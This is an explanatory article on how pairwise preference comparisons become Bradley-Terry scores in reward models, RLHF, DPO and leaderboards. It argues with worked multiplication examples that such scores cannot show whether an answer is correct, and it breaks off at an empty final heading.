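# What pairwise preference comparisons cannot express about correctness

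## How does a choice between two answers become a score?

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict text from very large collections of it. Developers then train it further so that its answers suit the people who use it. Much of this further training uses pairwise comparisons, in which a judge reads a prompt and two answers and records which answer is better. Public rankings of models often use such comparisons too. Developers convert the verdicts into scores, one number for each answer or each system, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Others have since applied it to chess players, college sports teams, wines and academic journals. People often only want to know which of these is better, but with answers to questions they usually also want to know whether the better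 one is right.

### What the judge sees and records

Take the question "What is 17 times 24?", to which the right answer is 408, and suppose that a model offers four replies:

- 408, the correct answer;
- 398, at the end of neatly laid out working in which 17 times 4 comes to 58 instead of 68;
- 41, a careless answer that adds the two numbers instead of multiplying them;
- "I am not sure."

The judge sees the question and two of the replies and records only a choice, for example that 408 is better than 398. The entry is the same whether the judge worked out the product or followed a hunch. A judge who prefers 398 to 41, knowing that both are wrong, leaves an entry of the same form.

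*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI gathered such data for InstructGPT, an early model built to follow instructions. OpenAI hired 40 contractors using a screening test. They ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons.

The judge need not be a person. An LLM judge is a language model that compares answers in a person's place, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, mention work in which people supply only a written rubric and a model does the comparing. They also give a practical reason for collecting comparisons at all: it is often easier to get people to judge relative quality than to get experts to write good answers. (Many also hold that comparing is easier than grading.)

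### The formula and a worked fit

In the Bradley-Terry model each answer has a score, *s*, and the chance that answer A beats answer B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, usually written σ, applied to A's score minus B's score. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 0.5 chance of being chosen. As A's lead over B grows, A's chance approaches 1 but never reaches it.

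Suppose now that 100 judges compare each pair among the three numerical answers. Of these, 73 choose 408 over 398, 73 choose 398 over 41, and 88 choose 408 over 41. Scores of 2 for 408, 1 for 398 and 0 for 41 reproduce all three results:

| Pair | Gap between scores | Chance that the higher-scored answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 408 against 398 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 398 against 41 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 408 against 41 | 2 | 0.88 |

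The last row follows from the other two, because odds multiply in this model. A chance of 0.73 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and 2.7 times 2.7 is a little over 7, which corresponds to a chance of 0.88. If 95 judges had chosen 408 over 41, no three scores could have matched all the results. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts how the statistician I. J. Good derived the whole formula from this multiplication of odds in 1955. The score for "I am not sure" would depend on the judges. Those who value candour may put it above 398, while those who want a number, even a wrong one, may put it below 41.

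In practice the scores are unknown and a computer searches for them. It looks for the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable, which amounts to minimising a loss, a penalty averaged over all comparisons:

$$L = -\log \sigma(s_{\text{winner}} - s_{\text{loser}})$$

With scores of 2 and 1, a verdict for 408 over 398 has a loss of 0.31, and the opposite verdict has a loss of 1.31. During the search, each verdict for 408 widens the gap with a strength of 0.27, the chance that the model had given to the other outcome, and each verdict for 398 narrows it with a strength of 0.73. With 73 verdicts for 408 and 27 for 398, the two effects balance and the gap stays at 1. If all 100 judges had chosen 408, no verdict would narrow the gap and it would grow without limit. For this reason, Hamilton and colleagues require that, however one splits the items into two groups, each group has at least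 one win over the other.

### From scores to training and rankings

A table of scores works for three answers but not for a chatbot, which writes a new answer almost every time. Developers therefore train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Rafailov and colleagues describe the usual construction as a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network until the loss above is small over the collected comparisons.

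The reward model has little data on any particular answer. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that developers typically have N/2 comparisons for N answers, so each answer is compared only once. Estimating a separate score for each answer would take a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N. The network compensates by using features that answers share, which lets it score an answer that no judge has seen. As a result, the score of 398 may depend a good deal on how often judges preferred neat layouts on other questions.

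In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then replaces the judges. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training also applies a penalty, weighted by β, that grows as the language model moves further from its starting version. Without this penalty, the language model could begin to produce kinds of text that the reward model scores unreliably.

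Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons and drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result about RLHF. If π_ref(y|x) is the chance that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, the best model under the penalty is

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{s(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) makes the chances add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

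$$s(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is very expensive to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt and vanishes when one subtracts one score from the other. What remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

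Here y_w is the winning answer and y_l the losing one. If training has doubled the model's chance of writing 408 and halved its chance of writing 398, the implied gap between their scores is β log 4. The language model thus acts as its own reward model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) observe in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that DPO still reduces each preference to one number per answer, as RLHF does. A limit of the comparisons or of the Bradley-Terry formula therefore also applies to DPO.

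Leaderboards are closer to what Bradley and Terry had in mind. On a site such as Chatbot Arena, the competitors are whole systems, and every win or loss, on any prompt, counts towards a system's score. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 dataset from the site with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, about 26,000 per model. Nobody has to predict the score of a system that has not been compared.

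### Where the formula comes from

One can reach the formula from a simple picture of judging. Each answer has a fixed hidden quality, its score, but what a judge perceives on a given occasion is the score plus some random noise. The judge picks whichever answer seems better at that moment. Let the noise follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Then the chance that B's perceived quality falls below x is

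$$\exp(-e^{s_B}e^{-x})$$

and the density of A's perceived quality at x is

$$e^{s_A}e^{-x}\exp(-e^{s_A}e^{-x})$$

A wins if its perceived quality is x and B's is lower. Multiplying the two expressions and integrating over every possible x gives

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{s_A}e^{-x}\exp\!\left(-(e^{s_A}+e^{s_B})e^{-x}\right)dx = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}}$$

The substitution t = e^(−x) turns the integral into that of a plain exponential, which gives the last step.

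Thompson and Singh gave a psychological explanation for Gumbel noise in 1967, which Hamilton and colleagues retell. If a sensation is the strongest of a large number of small stimuli, its distribution is typically Gumbel, and if it is their average, its distribution is normal. For language models, Sun and colleagues attribute the randomness to which annotator happens to get the pair, since each annotator has fixed leanings for or against particular answers. Normal noise gives very similar fits in practice, so the shape of the noise matters less than the assumption that each answer has a single hidden quality.

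The picture goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, whose *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) assumed normally distributed noise to place handwriting specimens and children's drawings on a scale of excellence. Soon afterwards, Ernst Zermelo published what is now called the Bradley-Terry formula for use in chess tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* (1982) traces his interest to taste tests and similar experiments for which "no natural measuring scale is available". In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from an axiom about choice among any number of options.

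### What the formula takes for granted

The formula uses one number per answer, the same for every judge, which can misrepresent judges who disagree. In one of the 1952 examples, two tasters compared pork roasts from pigs on three diets, each making five comparisons per pair of diets. In Bradley's summary, the first diet won 1 of its 10 comparisons with one taster and 7 of 10 with the other. Pooling the results gave it 8 wins in 20, which made it look slightly below average, though neither taster had judged it that way.

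Only differences between scores count, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. The model also assumes that the difference between two scores determines the odds, whatever the answers are like. Bradley reports that the model usually fitted his data on food and consumer products well, and that when it failed, one or more items often had a characteristic that the others lacked. "I am not sure" looks like such an item because it is the only one of the four replies that doesn't give a number. Raheja and Pochhi are less optimistic about language models and write that real preferences violate both the assumption that only differences count and the consistent ordering that comes with it.

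Every comparison must also produce a winner. Thurstone stated his law for experiments that allow no "equal" judgements, and the 1952 model does not allow ties either. A judge who finds the answers 398 and 41 equally useless must still choose one.

Finally, Luce's axiom requires that the odds between two answers not depend on which other answers are available. If judges choose among all three numerical answers, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give them shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the odds of 408 against 398 are still 2.7 to 1. If a reworded copy of the 398 answer is added, also with a score of 1, the predicted share of 408 drops to 0.53. But a judge who can multiply has no reason to choose 408 less often because the same wrong answer appears twice.

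### Correctness and preference

An answer is correct if it meets a standard that does not depend on which other answers are on offer. In the example, the standard is multiplication. The answer 408 is correct whether or not it is compared with another answer, and 398 is wrong even if every judge prefers it to 41. So correctness is a property of a single answer, unlike preference, which is a relation between two.

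In a companion paper, *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone drew a related distinction between his own law and Weber's law, an older rule about how large a physical difference must be before people notice it. Weber's law concerns correct judgements, because one can measure the stimuli and check who was right. For comparative judgement in general, Thurstone wrote, there can be "no objective criterion" of correctness, and his law uses only the proportions of similar judgements. He meant the correctness of the judge's verdict, and he intended his law to cover things like handwriting, where there may be no standard outside the judges. Arithmetic has such a standard, but the Bradley-Terry fit doesn't use it and would run the same way if most of the judges had been wrong.

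Ouyang and colleagues report that their labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3, its predecessor of the same size, 85% of the time. That preference rate can't be used to work out how often the models made things up, so the team had to check outputs against a standard. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models invented information in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%.

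Andrich's 1978 derivation of the Bradley-Terry formula, which Hamilton and colleagues reproduce, does involve right and wrong. It begins with the Rasch model of examinations, in which a candidate's chance of passing a test is the logistic function of the candidate's ability minus the test's difficulty. Among tests that exactly one of two candidates passed, the chance that the first candidate was the one who passed is given by the Bradley-Terry formula, with abilities as scores. The test's difficulty, which affects how often either candidate passes, cancels out.

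## Why can the scores not say whether an answer is correct?

A comparison between two answers to the same prompt depends only on how they differ, so it cannot distinguish a pair of correct answers from a pair of incorrect ones. The comparisons therefore do not determine the part of each score that answers to the same prompt share. That part is needed to decide whether to trust a particular answer, though not to train a language model.

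### A shift that changes no prediction

Let s(x, A) be the score of answer A to prompt x. Pick an amount c(x) for each prompt, for instance 7 for one prompt and −40 for the next, and add it to the scores of all the answers to that prompt. The gap between two answers is then

$$\bigl(s(x,A)+c(x)\bigr)-\bigl(s(x,B)+c(x)\bigr)=s(x,A)-s(x,B)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only this gap, so its predicted probability for every pair is unchanged. If a judge chooses among three or more answers, each e^s is multiplied by the same factor e^(c(x)), which cancels from the predicted probabilities. The loss on each recorded verdict also stays the same, so minimising the loss cannot favour one c(x) over another. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) adds that the shift does not change best-of-N selection, which samples N answers and returns the one with the highest score.

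For example, judges might compare two replies to each of two multiplication questions. For 17 times 24, both replies correctly give 408, but only one shows its working. For 23 times 19, the right answer is 437 and both replies are wrong. One shows its working and reaches 427, while the other adds the numbers and gives 42. On each question, 73 of 100 judges choose the reply that shows its working.

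| Question | Replies | Correct? | One set of scores | Another set of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 times 24 | 408 with working; 408 alone | Both right | 2 and 1 | −5 and −6 |
| 23 times 19 | 427 with working; 42 alone | Both wrong | −5 and −6 | 2 and 1 |

Both sets of scores predict 0.73 for both questions. A threshold is the score above which an answer counts as correct. With the left-hand scores, a threshold of 0 accepts the two right answers and rejects the two wrong ones. With the right-hand scores, the same threshold does the opposite.

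More judges would not help. A split of 73 to 27 is exactly as probable with scores of 2 and 1 as with scores of −5 and −6. Suppose someone thinks beforehand that the two replies are equally likely to be both right or both wrong. By Bayes' rule they should still think so after seeing the split, and also after seeing 7,300 verdicts against 2,700, unless they have some reason to expect judges to divide differently over right answers than over wrong ones. (Doing the multiplication would settle the matter at once, but then the evidence comes from the multiplication.)

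The number of undetermined constants depends on which answers are compared with each other. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical result that scores are identifiable (uniquely determined by enough comparisons) up to one added constant if chains of comparisons connect all the items. Judges of language models normally compare answers to the same prompt, so no chain connects different prompts and each prompt has its own undetermined constant. The Bradley-Terry model does fix the unit of the scale, because it sets the amount of noise in judging and therefore what a gap of 1 means. If the noise can vary from answer to answer, as in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), the comparisons no longer determine the unit either.

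More data does determine the gaps between scores. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley-Terry training targets the scores whose predicted chances of one answer being preferred to another are closest to the real ones, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Enough data recovers the real preferences if they fit the Bradley-Terry formula; otherwise, some error remains however much data one collects. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted chances were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the preferences fitted the formula and 6.6 points when they did not. The paper's error bounds all concern gaps between the scores of answers to the same prompt.

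The same paper gives the scores a concrete reading. Suppose that the winning and the losing answers to a prompt come from two sources, independently of each other. Then these scores fit the preferences exactly:

$$s(x,y)=\log\frac{p_{\text{win}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{lose}}(y\mid x)}$$

A score of 0 does not separate correct answers from wrong ones. It means only that an answer appears equally often among winners and losers. For each prompt, the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1 among winners and also among losers, so unless the two sets of probabilities are identical, some answers must score above 0 and others below. This is true even when every answer to the prompt is wrong.

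### What a large gap means

One might still hope that a clear lead is a sign of correctness. In the Bradley-Terry model the gap between two answers is the logarithm of the odds with which judges choose one over the other:

$$s_A-s_B=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here p is the share of judges who choose A. The gap grows with their agreement, whatever they happen to agree about.

Suppose a question about the dose of a drug, which most judges cannot check, has three replies: a plain correct one, a plain wrong one, and a wrong one with a neat layout. Of 100 judges, 60 choose the plain correct reply over the plain wrong one, which gives a score gap of 0.41. Nearly everyone likes the layout, so 95 of 100 choose the neat wrong reply over the plain wrong one, a gap of 2.94. The neat wrong reply therefore scores 2.53 higher than the plain correct one, and the model predicts that 93% of judges would choose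 it, although no judge has compared the two directly. Best-of-N would also return the neat wrong reply. If judges did compare the two and mostly chose the correct one, the fitted scores would be a compromise between the conflicting comparisons.

The gap between two scores also doesn't reflect how much the difference matters to a judge. If 90 judges slightly prefer an answer for its confident tone and 10 reject it because they know it is dangerously false, the confident answer still scores 2.2 higher. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that Bradley-Terry training works like a Borda count when judges differ in ways the data do not record. A Borda count is a voting rule that ranks an option by how often it beats the others, and that order can differ from the order of average value. Disagreement is common enough for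 this to matter. The same paper puts agreement between annotators at about 63% on Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness.

Large gaps are also the hardest to estimate. An agreement of 98.01% corresponds to a gap of 3.9 and one of 99.99% to a gap of 9.2, although the two differ by only 2 judges in 100. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show how such differences spread to other pairs. In their example the data contain a 99% preference for A over C and a 2% preference for C over B. Two training runs reproduce the 2% exactly but learn 99.99% and 98.01% in place of the 99%. The formula then gives A a chance of 0.995 against B after one run and 0.50 after the other. (The paper prints 0.96 for the higher figure, apparently a slip.)

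Pukdee and colleagues found on real data that wide gaps between scores don't guarantee reliable rankings. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions, using another reward model to determine the expected order of each test pair. Two safety-focused datasets produced wider average gaps than SHP, a dataset of preferences from Reddit, but the models trained on them ranked only 74% and 75% of the test pairs in the expected order, compared with 78% for SHP. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the training comparisons cover the kinds of contrast in the test.

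### Why training works without the constant

None of this need trouble a developer who only wants to use the scores for training. Adding c(x) to the scores in the earlier formula for the best model under the RLHF penalty gives

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(s(x,y)+c(x))/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{(s(x,y')+c(x))/\beta}}
=\frac{e^{c(x)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{s(x,y)/\beta}}{e^{c(x)/\beta}\,Z(x)}$$

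and the factor e^(c(x)/β) cancels. Let β be 1, and suppose that the starting model gives only the two replies in the table, with equal chances. After training, it gives the reply with working 73% of the time, whether the scores are 2 and 1 or −5 and −6.

The cancellation holds even if training never reaches the ideal model. Adding c(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x raises a model's average score for that prompt by c(x), whatever the model writes. This adds a fixed amount to the quantity that training maximises, so it cannot change which model scores best. A large c(x) can make individual training steps noisier, so many training methods subtract the average score of the answers sampled for a prompt, which removes c(x). In DPO, c(x) cancels in the loss, as Z(x) does.

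Sun and colleagues argue for an even weaker requirement. They call a reward model order-consistent if it ranks answers in the same order as the true scores, and they note that any such model is good enough for picking the best of a set of samples (best-of-N), even if it mispredicts how many judges will prefer one answer to another. Doubling all the scores in the table, for example, raises the 73% to 88% but does not change the best-of-N choice. Their argument applies less to training under a penalty, where the size of the gaps between scores still matters.

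Comparisons suit training well as long as the aim is to move a model towards the better of the answers it can already give. For 23 times 19, this training makes 427 more likely, although the correct answer is 437.

### Decisions that need the constant

Difficulties begin when a developer uses a score outside the set of answers to one prompt. Four uses are common:

- A chatbot writes several answers and shows the best one only if its score is high enough, and otherwise says that it does not know.
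- A developer pools answers to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring 30% as training data.
- A system goes on sampling answers until one of them is good enough. (With a fixed number of samples it would just return the best.)
- A system compares scores across prompts to find the questions that a small model handles badly, and sends those to a larger one.

In each case the result depends on c(x). With one set of scores from the table, the chatbot would show 408 and withhold 427, and with the other set it would do the reverse.

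*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a Bradley-Terry score is not a probability of being correct. For routing between models or for safety checks, it recommends adding a calibration layer that turns scores into probabilities. Fitting this layer requires answers whose correctness is already known. A single curve from scores to probabilities works only if scores are already roughly comparable across prompts. It would fail on the two questions in the table, because a score of 2 belongs to a right answer on one and can equally well belong to a wrong answer on the other.

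A system can also abstain based on how much an answer's possible scores vary. Wang and colleagues' reward model draws many possible scores for an answer instead of one, and a system can reject answers whose scores are widely spread. Adding the constant c(x) shifts all the scores equally, so it doesn't change the spread. But the spread reflects uncertainty and disagreement, so a wrong answer that everyone would rate alike can pass.

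### Can a shared network supply the constant?

So far, each prompt has had its own free constant. In practice, one network scores the answers to every prompt, and it may apply the same standards to all of them. A simple reward model might add 1 if a reply shows its working and subtract 4 if the arithmetic is wrong. It would then give 1 and 0 to the two right answers in the table and −3 and −4 to the two wrong ones. Both gaps are 1, as they must be to fit the data, and a threshold of −1 separates the right answers from the wrong ones. The network could have learned the penalty of 4 from other prompts, where a right answer was compared with a wrong one.

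This is a serious argument, but it depends on two conditions. The network has to recognise the mistake in a question it has not seen, and on hard questions it may be unable to. Its score must also not vary with the prompt for irrelevant reasons. A term that depends only on the prompt, such as its length, cancels out of every comparison, so training on the data cannot correct it. Features of the answers can also distort the score. If judges prefer fuller working and hard questions attract longer working, a network may give high scores to answers to hard questions even though more of them are wrong.

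Some methods set the constant by convention. Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary classifier on single answers, labelled 1 if they won their comparison and 0 if they lost. In most of their experiments this gave better best-of-N results than Bradley-Terry training, though not when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Wang and colleagues needed a target score for every answer, which preference data don't contain, so they placed the targets symmetrically around 0, with the winner's target 1 above the loser's. Under either convention, 427 with working has the same target as 408 with working, because each won its comparison.

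Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested what the offsets of existing reward models contain. They took 378 prompts, each with four answers, from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models scored all 1,512 answers, and the researchers kept each model's top 30%. These had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for a selection by the ratings themselves. The researchers then removed most of each prompt's offset by subtracting the average score of twelve other answers to the same prompt. This changed no ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the three models trained on pairwise preferences alone, the drops were 0.15, 0.26 and 0.33 points. The offsets of these three models must therefore have contained useful information, although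 their training loss did not require it.

The result also holds for a standard closer to correctness. IFEval is a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. Removing the offsets lowered the share of selected answers that passed the strict check by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model.

The offsets contain some information about quality, but other measurements in the same study show that they also reflect a good deal besides quality. In the validation part of HelpSteer2, a later dataset, people's average ratings hardly differed between prompts, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the single-turn prompts by length, every released model they tested gave lower average scores to answers in the longer half, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while the human ratings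 showed no clear difference.

Developers can train a reward model to match human ratings by minimising its squared error. For each prompt, this error is the sum of two parts. The first depends on the differences between answers, and the second is the squared difference between the average score and the average rating. The offset c(x) affects only the second part. In a controlled experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical networks with and without the second part. Without it, the larger network ranked slightly more pairs correctly within prompts (76.1% against 75.3%), but the answers it selected across prompts were rated 0.12 points lower. In a separate experiment on HelpSteer2 pairs, a Bradley-Terry network selected answers rated 0.18 points lower than those selected by a network trained on the full ratings. A developer who chose between reward models by their accuracy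 on pairs could easily pick the worse one for filtering data.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

If the trouble is that no comparison links one prompt to another, an obvious remedy is to collect comparisons that do. Let a judge decide whether answer A to prompt x₁ is a better reply than answer B to prompt x₂. After a shift, the gap is

$$s(x_1,A)-s(x_2,B)+c(x_1)-c(x_2)$$

which stays the same only if c(x₁) equals c(x₂). Once chains of such comparisons connect all the prompts, a single constant remains for the whole dataset.

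Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to one prompt, and they give a reason to mix prompts. In their model, a judge is more likely to be right when the true scores of the two answers are further apart. Under fairly mild assumptions, answers to different prompts differ more on average than answers to the same prompt, so cross-prompt verdicts contain fewer errors. Their experiments covered six language models and two datasets, with 40,000 verdicts in the main setting. Reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons picked better answers than those trained on same-prompt comparisons. The advantage was largest when the two answers to a prompt were similar in quality, and it mostly vanished when their quality differed widely.

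These experiments do not show that cross-prompt comparisons give a usable threshold. Sun and colleagues evaluated each reward model by the answer it picked from 500 samples for the same prompt, and c(x) has no effect on that choice. Other reward models also made the comparisons, and they already put every answer to every prompt on one scale. A person would have to decide whether 408 is a better answer to a multiplication question than a certain poem is to a request for a poem, and may have no settled view. According to *ResponseRank*, if training compares answers only within separate domains, there is no basis for comparing scores between those domains.

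Even when reliable judges compare answers across prompts, adding the same constant to every score leaves the comparisons unchanged. A threshold of 0 therefore has no fixed meaning until another kind of judgement, such as an option to reject both answers, sets the zero point. A judge may also reasonably rank a thoughtful essay with one factual error above a correct answer to a trivial question. If the scores reflect that ranking, no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones, wherever the zero point is set.

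### How well one threshold works in practice

Most tests of reward models are not designed to check whether a score shows that an answer is correct. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a widely used benchmark, does test correctness, but only by comparing answers to the same prompt. The reward model has to give its highest score to the one correct answer among four. A part of the benchmark called Ties uses questions with several correct answers. It checks that all of them score above all the wrong ones, and that the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. This is closer to testing for a threshold, but the threshold can still differ between questions, so a reward model could get full marks even if its scores were shifted up or down by very different amounts from one question to the next.

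Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested score thresholds chosen on one set of prompts on another. For each model, they chose a threshold that kept 30% of the answers to half of the HelpSteer prompts. On the other half, it kept between 26% and 35%. On HelpSteer2, it kept between 46% and 60% for five of the six models. The two datasets differ in where the answers came from and how people rated them, so part of the increase may reflect better answers. A threshold chosen to limit the share of poor answers transferred more reliably. For four of the six models, the share of selected answers with ratings below 2 stayed within five percentage points of its original value. Both results concern helpfulness.

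The nearest recent measurement for correctness itself uses a different kind of reward. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) rewards a model according to a probability that a second model, the teacher, assigns to each answer, with indistinguishability as the aim. A probability has a fixed zero, so it lacks the free constant of a Bradley-Terry score. The paper reports the chance that a correct answer has a higher reward than a wrong one when both are drawn at random from the whole pool of prompts. This chance was 0.72 on CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning questions), 0.83 on GSM8K (mathematics problems), 0.78 on KodCode (programming tasks) and 0.88 on Spider (database queries). Asking the same teacher directly whether each answer was correct gave 0.80, 0.89, 0.80 and 0.87.

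With figures like these, the rewards of right and wrong answers overlap a good deal. If both sets of rewards were normally distributed with equal spread, and half the answers were right, the best single threshold would misclassify about 34% of answers at 0.72 and about 20% at 0.88.

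## What does a preference teach when both answers are wrong?

On hard questions, most comparisons are between two wrong answers. If a model gets a question right 2% of the time, 96% of the answer pairs sampled from it contain two wrong answers, and about 4% contain exactly one right answer. Training on pairs of wrong answers makes a model more likely to give the kind of wrong answer that judges prefer. In some experiments it also led to more right answers, but the gains varied greatly between tasks, and it is unclear how much the judges' choices contributed to them.

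### What a forced choice can record

A judge who has to choose between 398 and 41 as the product of 17 and 24 might pick 398 because it is only 10 away from the correct answer, 408, while 41 is 367 away. The judge might also prefer 398 because its working follows the right method with a single slip, or because it looks neater. The judge may also have guessed.

Here 398 is nearer to the truth, better reasoned and better presented, so we can't tell from the verdict which of these mattered to the judge. Comparing 398 with a bare guess of 409 would separate nearness from the other two. The guess is nearer to the truth but has no reasoning behind it, so a judge who cares about distance would choose 409, while one who reads the working or just likes a neat layout would choose 398. Judges may well rely more on layout, length and tone when they can't choose between answers by correctness.

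The training data contains none of this. A preference for 398 over 41 has the same form there as a preference for 408 over 398, and if the model scores the two answers in a pair equally, the loss is 0.69 for either pair.

### What a training step does with the pair

In DPO, let h be the implied gap between the scores of the chosen answer and the rejected one. A training step on one pair changes the model in the direction

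$$\beta\,\sigma(-h)\,\bigl(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\bigr)$$

where ∇ log π(y|x) is the change to the network's adjustable numbers that raises the chance of answer y fastest. With 398 as the chosen answer and 41 as the rejected one, the step raises the chance of 398 relative to that of 41. Before training h is 0, so the factor in front is β/2, as it would be for 408 over 398. Correctness does not appear in the expression.

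The effect on 408 depends on the starting model. Suppose that a model can give only the four replies from the original example, and that training can adjust the weight of each reply separately. Several steps on 398 over 41 might double the weight of 398 and halve that of 41. Rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1 gives these results for two different starting models:

| Reply | Model that often says 398 | Model that mostly says 41 |
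|---|---|---|
| 408 | 25% → 20% | 16% → 20% |
| 398 | 35% → 56% | 12% → 30% |
| 41 | 20% → 8% | 64% → 40% |
| "I am not sure" | 20% → 16% | 8% → 10% |

In the left-hand model, 398 gains more probability than 41 loses, so the other replies, including the right answer, 408, become less likely overall. In the right-hand model, 41 was so common that lowering its probability raises that of 408 as well as 398. The same label therefore makes the right answer less likely in one model and more likely in the other.

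The chosen answer need not become more likely either. DPO's loss depends on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so halving the probability of 398 and quartering that of 41 has the same effect on the loss as doubling the probability of 398 and leaving that of 41 unchanged. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs from much larger models. The probabilities of both answers fell, and the model got worse. When both answers are wrong, a fall in both could be good, as long as the probability moves to something better.

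### Can judges tell which wrong answer is better?

Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, asked what a developer could do on tasks for which no right answers are available. They needed some measure of how wrong an answer is, and they chose one for each of four tasks:

- In Knowledge Crosswords, a model fills three blanks with names that satisfy given facts, and the measure is the share of blanks it fills correctly.
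- In the shortest-path task from NLGraph, it is how far the length of the proposed path is from the true minimum. If the shortest path has length 5, an answer of 8 is less wrong than one of 11.
- For biographies of named people, it is the share of individual claims that Wikipedia passages support.
- In COM², a set of commonsense questions, it is a plausibility score from another model.

Three language models wrote ten answers to each question, and the researchers discarded the right ones. The same three models then acted as LLM judges. In one method, the judge compared two answers directly, and the researchers could discard verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places. In another, the judge graded answers from 0 to 5, and the researchers kept only pairs with a wide gap between the grades. The table gives the share of verdicts that agreed with the measure of wrongness, over all four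 tasks:

| Judge | Direct comparison, all verdicts | Direct comparison, order-proof verdicts | Grades, widest 50% of gaps | Grades, widest 10% of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 49.6% | 53.3% | 54.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.4% | 53.6% | 54.7% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 62.4% | 64.1% | 70.9% |

The paper's headline figure of 70.9% thus applies to the best judge on the 10% of pairs where its grades differed most. Across all pairs, GPT-4o's grades agreed with the measure only 39.3% of the time, largely because it often gave both answers the same grade, which counted as a miss. In unfiltered direct comparisons, the two weaker judges did no better than chance.

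Some of the judges' errors were systematic. GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict in both answer orders for only 12.8% of pairs, and Llama 3 8B for 28.6%. Random choices would match about half the time, so these two were probably often choosing by position. GPT-4o gave the same verdict for 59.8% of pairs, but it was much worse at judging its own mistakes than another model's. On the tenth of Knowledge Crosswords pairs with the widest gaps, it agreed with the measure on 79% of pairs written by Llama 3 8B and 40% of pairs it had written itself.

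Methods without a judge did little better. Preferring the answer a model gave most often scored about 56%, and preferring the longer answer scored slightly below 50%.

Small differences were the hardest to detect. In Knowledge Crosswords, accuracy averaged 64% when the answers differed by two blanks, but only 46% when one answer had one correct blank and the other had none. All these percentages also depend on how wrongness is measured. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a measure based on the final answer can miss the quality of the reasoning. Such a measure would count it as an error if a judge preferred 398 to a bare guess of 409.

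### Training on wrong answers only

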